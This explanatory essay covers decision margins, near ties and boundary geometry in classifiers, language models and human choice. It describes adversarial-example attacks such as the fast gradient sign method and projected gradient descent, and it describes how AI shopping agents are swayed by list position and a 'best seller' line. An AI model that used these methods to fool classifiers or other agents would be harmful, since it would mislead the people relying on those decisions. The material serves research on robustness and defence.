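# Why near-tie decisions are easy to exploit: decision margins and the geometry of boundaries

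## What is a near tie, and when does it flip?

A near tie is a decision in which the winning option's lead over its closest rival is small compared with the disturbances the decision is likely to meet. Examples include a shopper hesitating between two kettles and an image classifier that gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49%. Changing the order of the options or a single word in a description can reverse such a decision. Whoever controls that detail has some control over the outcome, which is why near ties interest people who study persuasion, statistical testing and the security of machine-learning systems.

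In the simplest model, a decider scores two options, A and B, and takes the one with the higher score. Let m be A's score minus B's. The decider takes A when m is positive and B when m is negative. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which m equals zero. The *decision margin* is the absolute value of m, measured on the decider's own scale. For a consumer in economics, that scale is utility. For a language model, it is usually the logit, the raw score the model computes for an answer before it turns scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, the difference between their logits is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, define the margin this way for models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. The simple model assumes that both options can be scored on one scale,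 which some philosophers deny for hard choices between unlike values.

Suppose the situation changes, for example because someone rewords the question or adds a document. The *push* is how far the change moves the margin toward the rival. If A leads by m and the push is d, A's lead becomes m − d, and the choice *flips* when d is greater than m.

*Sensitivity* is how strongly a given change pushes a given decider on a given item. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why it should be distinguished from the margin. They added a random Wikipedia passage, unrelated to the image, to each question. In a second condition, they also put a line before the passage saying it might be related to the image. On one benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B changed 4.3% of its answers with the passage alone and 42.0% with the extra line. InternVL3-8B changed 7.8% and 7.9%, respectively. The images, questions and starting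 margins were the same in both conditions, so the line made the pushes on Qwen2-VL-7B far larger. It had almost no effect on how often InternVL3-8B changed its answers.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose an agent, human or software, chooses suppliers for a company based on price and labour standards. It marks each supplier out of 100 on both and averages the two marks. Supplier A gets 52 for price and 70 for labour standards, an average of 61. Supplier B is cheaper but has worse labour standards, so it gets 70 and 50, an average of 60. The agent buys from A, with a margin of one point.

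Small changes can reverse this result. If A's labour mark drops from 70 to 67, its total falls to 59.5 and B wins. If B instead lowers its price enough to gain three marks, B wins with 61.5. The result can also flip when the marks stay the same. If the agent gives price 53% of the weight instead of 50%, perhaps because the request mentioned the budget twice, A scores 60.46 and B wins with 60.60.

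Now suppose A scores 66 for price and 94 for labour standards, making the totals 80 for A and 60 for B. A's labour mark would have to fall by more than 40 before the order changed. Even a perfect price mark would raise B's total only to 75, still below A's. The weight on price would have to rise from 50% to about 92% to change the order. Such changes are possible in principle, but an agent that made one would be responding to very different facts or applying a very different policy.

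A one-point lead is small here only because the likely changes to the scores are larger. A lead of 61 to 60 would be secure if the agent's marks never varied by more than a tenth of a point and nobody could influence the weights. If inspectors routinely disagreed by 50 marks about the same factory, even 80 to 60 would be a near tie.

### Noise, evidence and framing

The source of a push doesn't affect whether it meets the flip condition, but it matters to anyone judging the decision, because a flip can be an accident, a correction or a mistake.

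Some disturbances are random rather than aimed at changing a decision. The agent might misread a smudged figure, or a language model might sample its words with some randomness. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates how often random noise changes the choices of models that have been compressed to need fewer resources. Compression disturbs the logit of every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the paper treats these disturbances as independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The gap between the top two candidates then changes by a random amount with standard deviation √2·σ, and the choice flips when the gap shrinks by more than its own size. For small σ, the share of choices that flip is about ρ(0)·σ/√π, where ρ(0) is the density of gaps at zero, or roughly how common near ties are. Under this approximation,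 doubling either σ or ρ(0) doubles the share of flips. The approximation is decent but tends to overestimate flips. For the same overall disturbance of the output probabilities, artificial noise produced a median of 14% more flips than real compression methods did.

A push that comes from evidence should be able to change the decision. Suppose an auditor reports that A's factory locks its fire exits, and A's labour mark falls from 70 to 60. A now scores 56 and loses. The agent has changed its mind for a good reason, and an agent that never changed its choice in response to such reports would be a worse buyer.

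Framing changes how a choice is described without changing the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) repeats the stock example of a surgeon who can cite either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. Supplier A might likewise report either that 97 of 100 inspected shifts kept within the legal hours or that 3 broke them.

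The order of a list can have a similar effect. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) gave AI shopping agents a list of eight products and estimated how each position affected a product's chance of being chosen. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), being listed first rather than last raised the log-odds of being chosen by 2.01. If two products were otherwise identical, the odds would be about 7.5 to 1 in favor of the one listed first over the one listed last.

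### What makes a push manipulation

From here on, *manipulation* means choosing a push to get a particular outcome, by means that give the decider no good reason to change its decision. A misread figure is not manipulation, because nobody chose it. Sending the agent a true and representative audit is not manipulation either, because the audit gives the agent a good reason to change. A supplier manipulates the agent if it pays for first place in the list because the agent favours first place, or if it submits the same bid repeatedly until the agent's randomness produces the answer it wants.

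Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main proposals into accounts on which manipulation bypasses or undermines reason, accounts that treat it as trickery and accounts that treat it as pressure, and it gives counterexamples to each. Manipulation need not be hidden, since guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, and it need not be trickery, since peer pressure can work without a false belief. The definition above is closest to Moti Gorin's, on which manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and it shares a problem with his. If "no good reason" is read strictly, the definition may cover too much. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to gain from an impression that reveals little about their daily work, but few people would call that manipulation.

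Selective truth and unavoidable framing are especially awkward cases near a tie. If A commissions five audits and forwards the best, every sentence the agent reads is accurate, but A made the selection to influence the outcome, and the agent would have scored the full set differently. This counts as manipulation because a chosen sample does not support the conclusion the agent will draw from it. Framing is harder to classify when nobody can avoid it. The surgeon has to state the figure one way or the other, and some defenders of nudges (small, non-coercive changes to how a choice is presented) infer that picking a frame on purpose is harmless. The encyclopedia replies with the example of a passenger on a packed subway train, who is bound to bump into people but is not entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. The reply seems right, because the fact that some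 influence is unavoidable does not excuse aiming it at a particular outcome.

A manipulated decision can still be a good one. B may be the better supplier even if it won the contract because of its place in the list.

### The logistic choice curve

So far the model has treated each choice as certain once the scores are fixed. Real deciders are less consistent, and the usual way to allow for this is to let the probability of choosing A rise smoothly with its lead:

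p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/t))

Here t is the noise level, in the same units as m. When t is close to zero, the curve is nearly a step, and the decider takes the higher score almost every time. When t is large, the curve is shallow and the choice approaches a coin toss. If t is two points, the purchasing agent would choose A about 62% of the time when A leads 61 to 60, and more than 99.9% of the time when A leads 80 to 60. Train (2012), in *Logit*, traces the formula to R. Duncan Luce in 1959 and credits Jacob Marschak with showing, a year later, that it is consistent with utility maximization. If random errors with a particular distribution are added to both scores and the decider always takes the higher result, the choices have exactly these probabilities.

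The slope of the curve is p(1 − p)/t. It peaks at 1/(4t) when p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The same push therefore changes the choice rate by very different amounts, depending on the starting value of p. The table shows the effect of a push of 0.5t against A.

| Lead of A before the push | Rate of choosing A before | Rate after | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
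| 0 (exact tie) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 12.2 |
| 1t | 0.73 | 0.62 | 10.9 |
| 2t | 0.88 | 0.82 | 6.3 |
| 3t | 0.95 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| 4t | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.1 |

The push is 0.5t in every row and lowers the odds of choosing A by the same 39%, so the decider is equally sensitive in each. Only the drop in percentage points differs. A 12-point effect on close choices and a 3-point effect on clear ones would therefore not be evidence that people or models are more suggestible when they are torn.

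Psychologists have long known about the general problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that differences between effects on response probability mean little until the researcher specifies how probability maps onto the underlying quantity. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, surveyed the field 33 years later and made the same case with fresh examples. If an effect is larger in one condition than in another but has the same direction in both, changing the measuring scale can make the difference disappear. The logistic curve is itself an assumption. *Alternatives to Logistic Regression (Brief Overview)* relates Jonathan Nagler's point that logistic and probit models assume that individuals at a probability of 0.5 respond most to a change. If a researcher fits either curve and finds that undecided people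 move the most, the finding partly reflects the choice of curve.

An experiment similar to the purchasing example shows how much more a small nudge can matter when the options are closely matched. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models shop for one of two products, and in some trials added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under one title. The line made OpenAI's GPT-5 more likely to choose that product by 13.4 percentage points when the products differed in price and rating, 21.7 points when the ratings were equal, and 53.3 points when the prices were equal too.

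Both ends of the range could come from constant sensitivity to the sales line, without GPT-5 becoming four times as sensitive. If the line is always worth 1.2t to the product that carries it and the products are otherwise tied, the logistic curve has the agent taking a product 77% of the time when it carries the line and 23% of the time when its rival does, a gap of 54 points. If one product already leads by 3t, the gap is only 13 points. Sensitivity may still have changed, though. Cherep and colleagues selected new product pairs when they equalized the ratings, and they suspect that the agents work down a hierarchy of cues, with ratings first and price next, so a sales line may carry more weight once nothing else separates the products. Percentage points alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

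The same experiment gives a reason to measure margins on the decider's own scale. Two products with the same price and rating look like a tie to a human shopper, but they were far from tied for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. It preferred whichever product it had viewed first by 92.7 points, and the sales line had no measurable effect on it.

The flip condition compares a margin with a push, but the size of the input change needed to produce that push varies between systems. In the purchasing example, one point corresponded to two marks for labour standards, but image classifiers can reverse a confident answer after an alteration too slight for a person to see. It also matters how much pushes vary. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on altered French inputs and found that correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of cases with the smallest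 initial margins, as one would expect if the edits pushed about equally hard everywhere. If some changes push many times harder than others, the margin may not show which decisions are safe.

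## How small a change in the input is enough to cross the boundary?

Someone who wants to flip a decision can usually edit the input, such as the marks on a bid, the wording of a request or the pixels of a photograph, but can rarely edit the decider's scores. The *boundary distance* is the size of the smallest input change that reverses the choice. It is measured in units of the input, while the margin is measured in units of score, so converting between them depends on how fast the score changes as the input changes.

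### The distance to a straight boundary

The exchange rate is easiest to find when the score is linear. Suppose the input is a list of numbers, x, and A's lead over B is

m = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The boundary, where m is zero, is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, for more than three.

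If someone changes the input by r, the lead changes by w·r. To reach the boundary they need w·r = −m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of w·r to ||w|| × ||r||, where the bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The change must therefore have a length of at least

|w·x + b| / ||w||

A change of exactly this length reaches the boundary if it is perpendicular to the boundary, either along w or directly against it. So the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the slope, where the slope is the most the score can change per unit of movement.

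The purchasing agent is a linear decider with four inputs, a price mark and a labour mark for each supplier. Its weights are 0.5 for each of A's marks and −0.5 for each of B's, so ||w|| is 1 and A's one-point lead puts the input exactly one unit from the boundary. B could close the gap by gaining two marks on price alone, a change of length 2. The smallest change that closes it has length 1, and lowers both of A's marks by 0.5 while raising both of B's by 0.5.

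Multiplying w and b by ten makes every margin ten times as large but doesn't change any input's distance from the boundary. A network whose answer leads by 20 logits is therefore not necessarily safer than one whose answer leads by 2.

Researchers who work with images often measure a change by the largest change to any single pixel instead of by Euclidean length. The distance to the boundary is then |m| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For the purchasing agent this distance is 1/2, which corresponds to a change of half a mark in every score.

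### Equal margins at unequal distances

Most deciders are not linear. Their slope varies from one input to another, so inputs with equal margins can lie at different distances from the boundary. For example, a gardener might use the temperature to decide whether to leave seedlings outdoors or bring them in. The margin in favor of leaving them out is zero at 0°C, rises steadily to 10 points at 1°C, stays there until 20°C, then falls by one point per degree to zero at 30°C. The margin is 2 points at both 0.2°C and 28°C, but it takes a drop of only 0.2 degrees to reach the boundary from the first temperature and a rise of 2 degrees from the second. The distance is ten times larger at 28°C because the margin changes by 1 point per degree there, compared with 10 points per degree at 0.2°C.

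A limit on the slope still gives a guarantee. Let L be the most that the lead can change per unit of movement. Moving the input by a distance s removes at most L × s from the lead, so the choice cannot flip while L × s is smaller than m:

boundary distance ≥ m / L

In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) proves a version of this result for classifiers with many classes. L must limit how fast the winner's lead over each rival can change, but only within some radius of the input. The predicted class then stays the same for any change to the input smaller than both that radius and m/L.

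Similar bounds start from the scores themselves. *FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on the robustness of foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), uses a bound on how far each score can move. If no score moves by more than ε, the winner can fall by at most ε and its rival can rise by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε rules out a flip. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, take the Euclidean length of the list of all score changes and prove that a flip requires the margin to be no more than √2 times that length. The factor is √2 because only two scores matter, and if one falls by a and the other rises by b, then a + b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²).

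Some classifiers have a limit on the slope built into their design. A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few example points for each class and gives a new input the class of the closest one. If the input moves by a distance s, the winning prototype gets at most s farther away and a rival gets at most s closer. The decision therefore can't change if the input moves less than half the difference between the two starting distances. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) builds on this property, which lets a program certify a decision in closed form without running an attack.

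These bounds can show that a decision is safe, but none can show that one is in danger. For the gardener, the overall L is 10, so m/L gives a safe distance of 0.2 degrees at both temperatures. The true distance is 0.2 degrees in the cold, but 2 degrees in the heat. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) notes a related problem with ensembles of decision trees. Points close to a high-margin point keep its prediction, but a score near zero, which is a near-tie for the model, can occur far from the Bayes boundary, where the two classes really are equally likely.

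### Why many dimensions help an attacker

Suppose a linear classifier takes 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale image, and every weight is either +1 or −1. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and few people would notice.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel with a positive weight and raise every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so 10,000 changes lower it by 100. If each pixel instead goes up or down independently with equal probability, most of the changes cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the score typically moves by about 1.

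The chosen and random changes both alter every pixel by the same amount and have a Euclidean length of 1. The chosen change is twice what is needed to erase a lead of 50, which would be overwhelming in log-odds. Random noise of the same size would have to land 50 standard deviations from its mean to erase that lead. With n inputs, the effect of the chosen change grows in proportion to n and that of the random change in proportion to √n, so the attacker has an advantage by a factor of √n. The purchasing agent has only four marks, so the factor there is 2.

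Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why image classifiers were so easy to fool. In a linear model, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the score by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. An image can have so many inputs that the score moves a long way even when ε is too small for the image file to record. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel by ε in the direction that would raise the network's training error.

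They also pointed out that random noise with a mean of zero has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum. One of their control experiments supports this. Without noise or attacked images in its training, a network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on attacked images, now called adversarial training, reduced it to 17.9%.

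In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) bounded the gap between random and worst-case changes. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), had defined robustness to each kind of change for classifiers with two classes. For a linear classifier with d inputs, Fawzi and colleagues proved that a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times the boundary distance to flip the label, because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary and only about 1/√d of its length points toward the other side. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so the photograph can tolerate a lot of random noise even when it is very close to a boundary.

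An attacker can benefit from partial control of the input. If the attacker can change the input only along m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest change that crosses the boundary is about √(d/m) times the boundary distance. Controlling a random 1% of the directions brings this factor down to about 10, however large d is.

These results carry over to boundaries that curve gently. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature at a point by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. For a single random direction, their proof requires the ball's radius to be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, which is a demanding condition in high dimensions. They still report that the √(d/m) estimate was very accurate for the deep networks they tried.

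Goodfellow and colleagues' claim about linearity has held up less well. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) worked out exactly where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to the next. The line from an image to its adversarial copy crossed many pieces. Fast gradient sign method directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did, the opposite of what the linear account would suggest. This rules out the literal version of the account, in which the network is a single linear function all the way from the original image to the altered one. The argument about aligned changes still holds, because their effects can add up from piece to piece even when the slope keeps changing.

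### Adversarial examples and confident answers

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. Christian Szegedy and others described them in neural networks in 2014. Slight alterations changed even answers with wide margins, although the idea of a near tie suggests that only answers with narrow margins should be vulnerable.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. A neural network that misclassified 89.4% of altered digits gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. For GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs, an invisible change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to alter the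 label of one image.

The wrong answers were confident because the fast gradient sign method doesn't stop at the boundary. It uses the full change that ε allows, and if the margin changes steeply with the input, the wrong class ends up well ahead. An attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change leaves the input just across the boundary, where the wrong class is only slightly ahead. The model's confidence in a wrong answer therefore depends partly on how far the attacker chose to move the input.

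Kalita and Singh's experiments show that mild changes behave differently from deliberately chosen ones. They altered images in six mild ways: a rotation of 2 degrees, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The networks used image features learned on another dataset, with a new final layer for the task. The size of the change in scores was almost unrelated to the starting margin (a rank correlation of −0.02 for convolutional networks). Because scores moved by similar amounts whether margins were thin or wide, the images whose classification changed were mostly those with thin margins.

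They then attacked networks that others had trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes. They used projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps and keeps every pixel's change within a fixed limit. On four networks, the attack changed the answer for 98% of images with a limit of 4/255 per pixel and for all of them with 8/255. The networks were mostly confident in their answers, as a similar one with a retrained final layer had an average confidence of 96%. Across a larger set of 14 networks, confidence was higher for an attacked image than for a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time at 4/255 and 98% at 8/255.

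A thin margin is therefore enough to make a decision fragile when slopes are similar across inputs, but a decision with a wide margin can also be fragile if an attacker finds a steep enough direction. Adversarial examples meet the flip condition, but they are a poor model of near ties. They fool a confident classifier because thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the scores, whereas a shopper torn between two kettles is easy to sway because the lead is small.

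A larger input change can also flip fewer answers than a smaller one when nobody is choosing the direction. On CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh found that a brightness change altered images about twice as much as JPEG compression did, with Euclidean distances of 19.1 and 9.3, but it flipped only 2.8% of answers, compared with 21.7% for compression.

### Margin consistency

If slopes were similar enough across inputs, the margin could serve as a proxy for the boundary distance. That would be useful because the margin takes only one run of the network to compute, while the exact boundary distance is intractable for deep networks and even a rough estimate requires running an attack on each input. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) asked when this substitution works.

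A classifier is *margin-consistent* if, for any inputs x₁ and x₂, x₁ is no farther from the decision boundary than x₂ exactly when the logit margin of x₁ is no greater than that of x₂. Distance and margin must put inputs in the same order, but they don't have to be proportional.

They prove that a detector needs exactly this property. An input is vulnerable if its distance to the boundary is at most some threshold ε. If a classifier is margin-consistent, then for every ε some cut-off on the margin separates vulnerable inputs from safe ones without error. In a finite sample, the margin of the vulnerable input farthest from the boundary works as the cut-off, because every input closer to the boundary has a smaller or equal margin and every input farther away has a larger one.

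The converse also holds. Suppose the classifier is not margin-consistent, so that x₁ has a margin no larger than x₂'s but lies farther from the boundary. If ε is x₂'s distance from the boundary, then x₂ is vulnerable and x₁ is safe, but any margin cut-off high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁.

A limit L on the margin's slope doesn't guarantee margin consistency, which means that inputs with larger margins are farther from the boundary. Suppose L is 1, and one input has a margin of 0.9 at distance 1 from the boundary, while another has a margin of 0.5 at distance 2. Both margins are within the bound of L times the distance, but the closer input has the larger margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency appears when the network's internal features preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. The slope toward the boundary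 would then be about the same everywhere.

They tested 32 networks that had all undergone some form of adversarial training, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each of the 10,000 test images, an attack called FAB searched for the closest point with a different label, with no limit on the size of the change. The distance to the point it found is an upper estimate of the distance to the boundary, since a closer point may exist. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with the networks' accuracy under a standard set of attacks limited to changes of that size. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

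They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Thirty of the 32 networks scored between 0.68 and 0.85. A value of 0.75 means that, ignoring ties, the image with the smaller margin is also closer to the boundary in 87.5% of pairs. The other two networks, DI0 and XU80, scored 0.28 and 0.43.

The table shows how well the margin identified images whose classification an attacker could change by altering each pixel by at most 8/255. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a random safe one, so guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how many safe images the detector flags when its cut-off is set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

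| Networks and score | Rank correlation | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10, logit margin | 0.68–0.82 | 93–98% | 13–33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100, logit margin | 0.74–0.85 | 94–98% | 12–30% |
| DI0, logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| DI0, learned substitute | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| XU80, logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| XU80, learned substitute | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

Even for the better networks, a detector that misses few vulnerable images raises a fair number of false alarms. For DI0 and XU80, it would flag most of the safe images. Yet XU80 classified 63.9% of the images correctly under attack, one of the better results in the group, so a network can be robust on average without its margins showing which decisions are robust. DI0 and XU80 were both trained with methods designed to enlarge boundary distances directly. That may not be a coincidence, but two networks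 are too few to tell.

For these two networks, the researchers trained a small additional network to produce a better score. It predicts the boundary distance from the features that the original network computes just before its final layer, and it was trained on estimated distances for 5,000 training images. The improvement in the table shows that the features contain information about the boundary that is lost in the margin. This method requires attacking several thousand images first.

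The pattern also held beyond the main test. Rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 for five networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and from 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against changes limited in Euclidean length. Where the correlation was high, attacking 500 images was enough to estimate accuracy under attack for the whole test set. These figures are all for ordinary test images, and the researchers left open whether the margin still works on inputs designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

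We can conclude little from their result about networks without adversarial training. The attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks showed that, at a limit of 8/255, an attacker can change the classification of practically every image. All the images then belong to the vulnerable group, so a detector has nothing to separate. A much smaller ε would split the images again, but invisible changes could still flip the decisions in both groups, with one group needing slightly larger changes. Identifying the images far from the boundary is useful only after adversarial training has given some of them a usable distance from it.

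### Work since 2024

Later researchers tried to both widen the margin and reduce the slope. Khazem adds two penalties to ordinary training. One applies when the correct class leads by less than one logit, and the other when the predicted probabilities change under slight noise or blur. With a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.9% to 43.5%. Accuracy on clean images rose by almost the same amount, from 87.6% to 91.1%, so the gain on corrupted images may not come from greater distances to the boundary. Khazem also acknowledges that stable predictions under sampled noise don't guarantee a limit on the worst-case slope, the quantity in the theorem.

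For networks without adversarial training, Kalita and Singh offer a more modest guarantee. They apply their six mild alterations to 1,000 unlabelled images and, for each image, multiply the largest change in the scores by √2. They then choose a threshold that about 95% of these values fall below and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it. If the new images resemble the old ones, the chance that an image is certified and one of the alterations still flips its label is at most 5%. Across 84 runs, this happened to 0.02% of images on average.

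The rule manages this partly by certifying few decisions. It certified 23% of images overall, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, another image collection. It also applies only to the six alterations, and an attacker can use a different one. Guarantees against every change up to a given size require a known limit on the slope or a different classifier, such as one that averages its answers over noisy copies of the input.

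### Boundaries in language models

Distance is harder to define for text, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a language model's boundary as the set of prompts for which the two most likely outputs, each a whole sequence of tokens, are equally likely. They calculate that a Qwen-3 model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a limit of 32,768 tokens per sequence has about 10^169,790 possible outputs, which is too many to compare.

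They instead give each prompt a height, the squared difference between the log-probabilities of its two likeliest outputs. The boundary is where the height is zero, and at a height of 4 the leading output is about 7.4 times as likely as the runner-up. They estimate the height by sampling a limited number of outputs and comparing the two likeliest, and they prove limits on the error. The height is a decision margin, and it doesn't measure how many words would have to change to reach the boundary. It can also be low for unimportant reasons, since two outputs that differ only in a comma count as different.

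Small changes are possible inside the model because it turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted its embedding until the top two candidate next tokens had nearly equal logits. They moved the embedding across a two-dimensional grid in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, up to 10⁻⁸ in each direction, and recorded which token ranked first at each point.

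The grid split into between 779 and 866 separate regions, depending on the directions, whereas a smooth boundary would have produced a few large ones. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different winners. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so some tiny changes vanish in the model's early layers while others grow as they pass through it. Most steps had no effect on the model's internal output, but a few produced sudden jumps. Dividing such a jump by the step that caused it can give a slope in the millions, and with L that large, the distance guaranteed by the bound m/L is close to zero.

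The erratic zone appears to be very thin. Islam and colleagues also applied microscopic changes to ordinary prompts from two collections, where the leading token was ahead by an average of 0.5 to 1 logit, and those leads barely changed. Someone who can only type text cannot deliberately change an embedding by 10⁻⁸. But rounding errors can differ between processors that add the same numbers in a different order, so a language model close enough to a tie could change its answer even if the prompt stays the same.

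## Why are people easiest to sway when two options seem equally good?

The logistic curve describes how often someone picks the better of two options, but it doesn't explain why the same person chooses differently on different occasions. Psychologists often explain this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favors one strongly enough. The model predicts that choices between options of similar value will be slow and inconsistent, and that a small bias will change many of them.

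### Noisy evidence and slow drift

In the model, a running tally starts at zero, rises with evidence for option A and falls with evidence for option B. The person takes A if the tally reaches +1 and B if it reaches −1. At each moment the tally changes by a steady amount, called the drift, plus random noise. The drift is proportional to the difference in value between the options. If A is much better, the tally climbs quickly and noise has little time to change the outcome. If A is only slightly better, the drift is small, and noise largely determines whether the tally reaches +1 or −1 first.

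With drift μ and noise variance σ² per unit of time, the probability of choosing A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ/σ²))

This is the logistic choice curve again, because μ is proportional to A's lead in value.

Some people start with a tally that already favours B, perhaps because they usually buy it. The table shows what happens if the tally starts at −0.2, a fifth of the way to B's barrier. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) provides the drift and noise, estimated from people choosing between snacks. The values come from the version of the model that ignores where people look. With these values, a one-point lead for A on the study's rating scale adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing A.

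| Lead of A in rating points | Average time to decide, neutral start | Rate of choosing A, neutral start | Rate with a head start for B | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 s | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 s | 0.73 | 0.64 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 0.95 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 s | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.2 |

The head start shifts the log-odds more when A leads by five points (1.02) than in an exact tie (0.41), but it changes fewer outcomes in that case because A's lead is so large.

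### How looking changes the comparison

Krajbich and colleagues added eye movements to the model. While a person looks at one item, the value of the other counts for less. If the ratings of the left and right items are L and R, the tally moves on average by

d(L − θR) per millisecond while the person looks left, and

d(θL − R) per millisecond while the person looks right.

Here d sets the speed, and θ is the fraction of the unwatched item's value that counts. Gaze makes no difference when θ = 1, and the unwatched item's value is ignored when θ = 0.

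Thirty-nine hungry people rated 70 foods from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between pairs while a camera tracked their eyes. They chose the higher-rated food only 78% of the time, and took about 0.2 seconds longer for each point the two ratings were closer together. The best estimate of θ for the whole group was 0.3. Individual estimates averaged 0.52 and varied a lot, but 35 of the 39 were below 1.

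Suppose the left snack has a rating of 6 and the right one a rating of 5. If the person divides their gaze evenly and θ is 0.3, the average drift is worth 0.65 rating points in favour of the left snack, and the person chooses it about 66% of the time. If they spend 60% of the time looking at the right snack instead, the drift becomes −0.12 and the rate falls to about 47%. With ratings of 9 and 5, the same shift in gaze only lowers the rate from about 93% to 83%. (These figures treat gaze as if it averaged out within each choice.)

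The participants were more likely to choose the snack they had looked at last. According to *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, they also tended to choose the one they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both the same. They looked at the left snack first 74% of the time, and those who did so more often also chose the left snack more often (a correlation of 0.38).

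However, a person who has already settled on a snack may keep looking at it until they press the key, so gaze could reflect a choice rather than cause it. The snack data contain some evidence of this. If gaze multiplies value, the last look should matter more when both snacks have high ratings, but it doesn't. Experiments that control attention are better evidence that gaze affects choice. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, manipulated attention during visual judgments and found that this biased the judgments in the way the model predicts. Gaze probably both influences and reflects choices, so estimates of θ from eye-tracking alone may exaggerate how much directing a person's gaze could change their choice.

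### Brighter snacks

A shop can make one product stand out from the others. In *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2012) tested how much this affects choices when preferences are strong and when they are weak. Seven hungry participants ranked 15 snacks, then each made 1,050 choices between pairs of them. In each trial, the researchers dimmed everything on the screen except one of the two snacks to 65% brightness. The display lasted 70 to 500 milliseconds, and participants then chose by looking toward the side with the snack they wanted.

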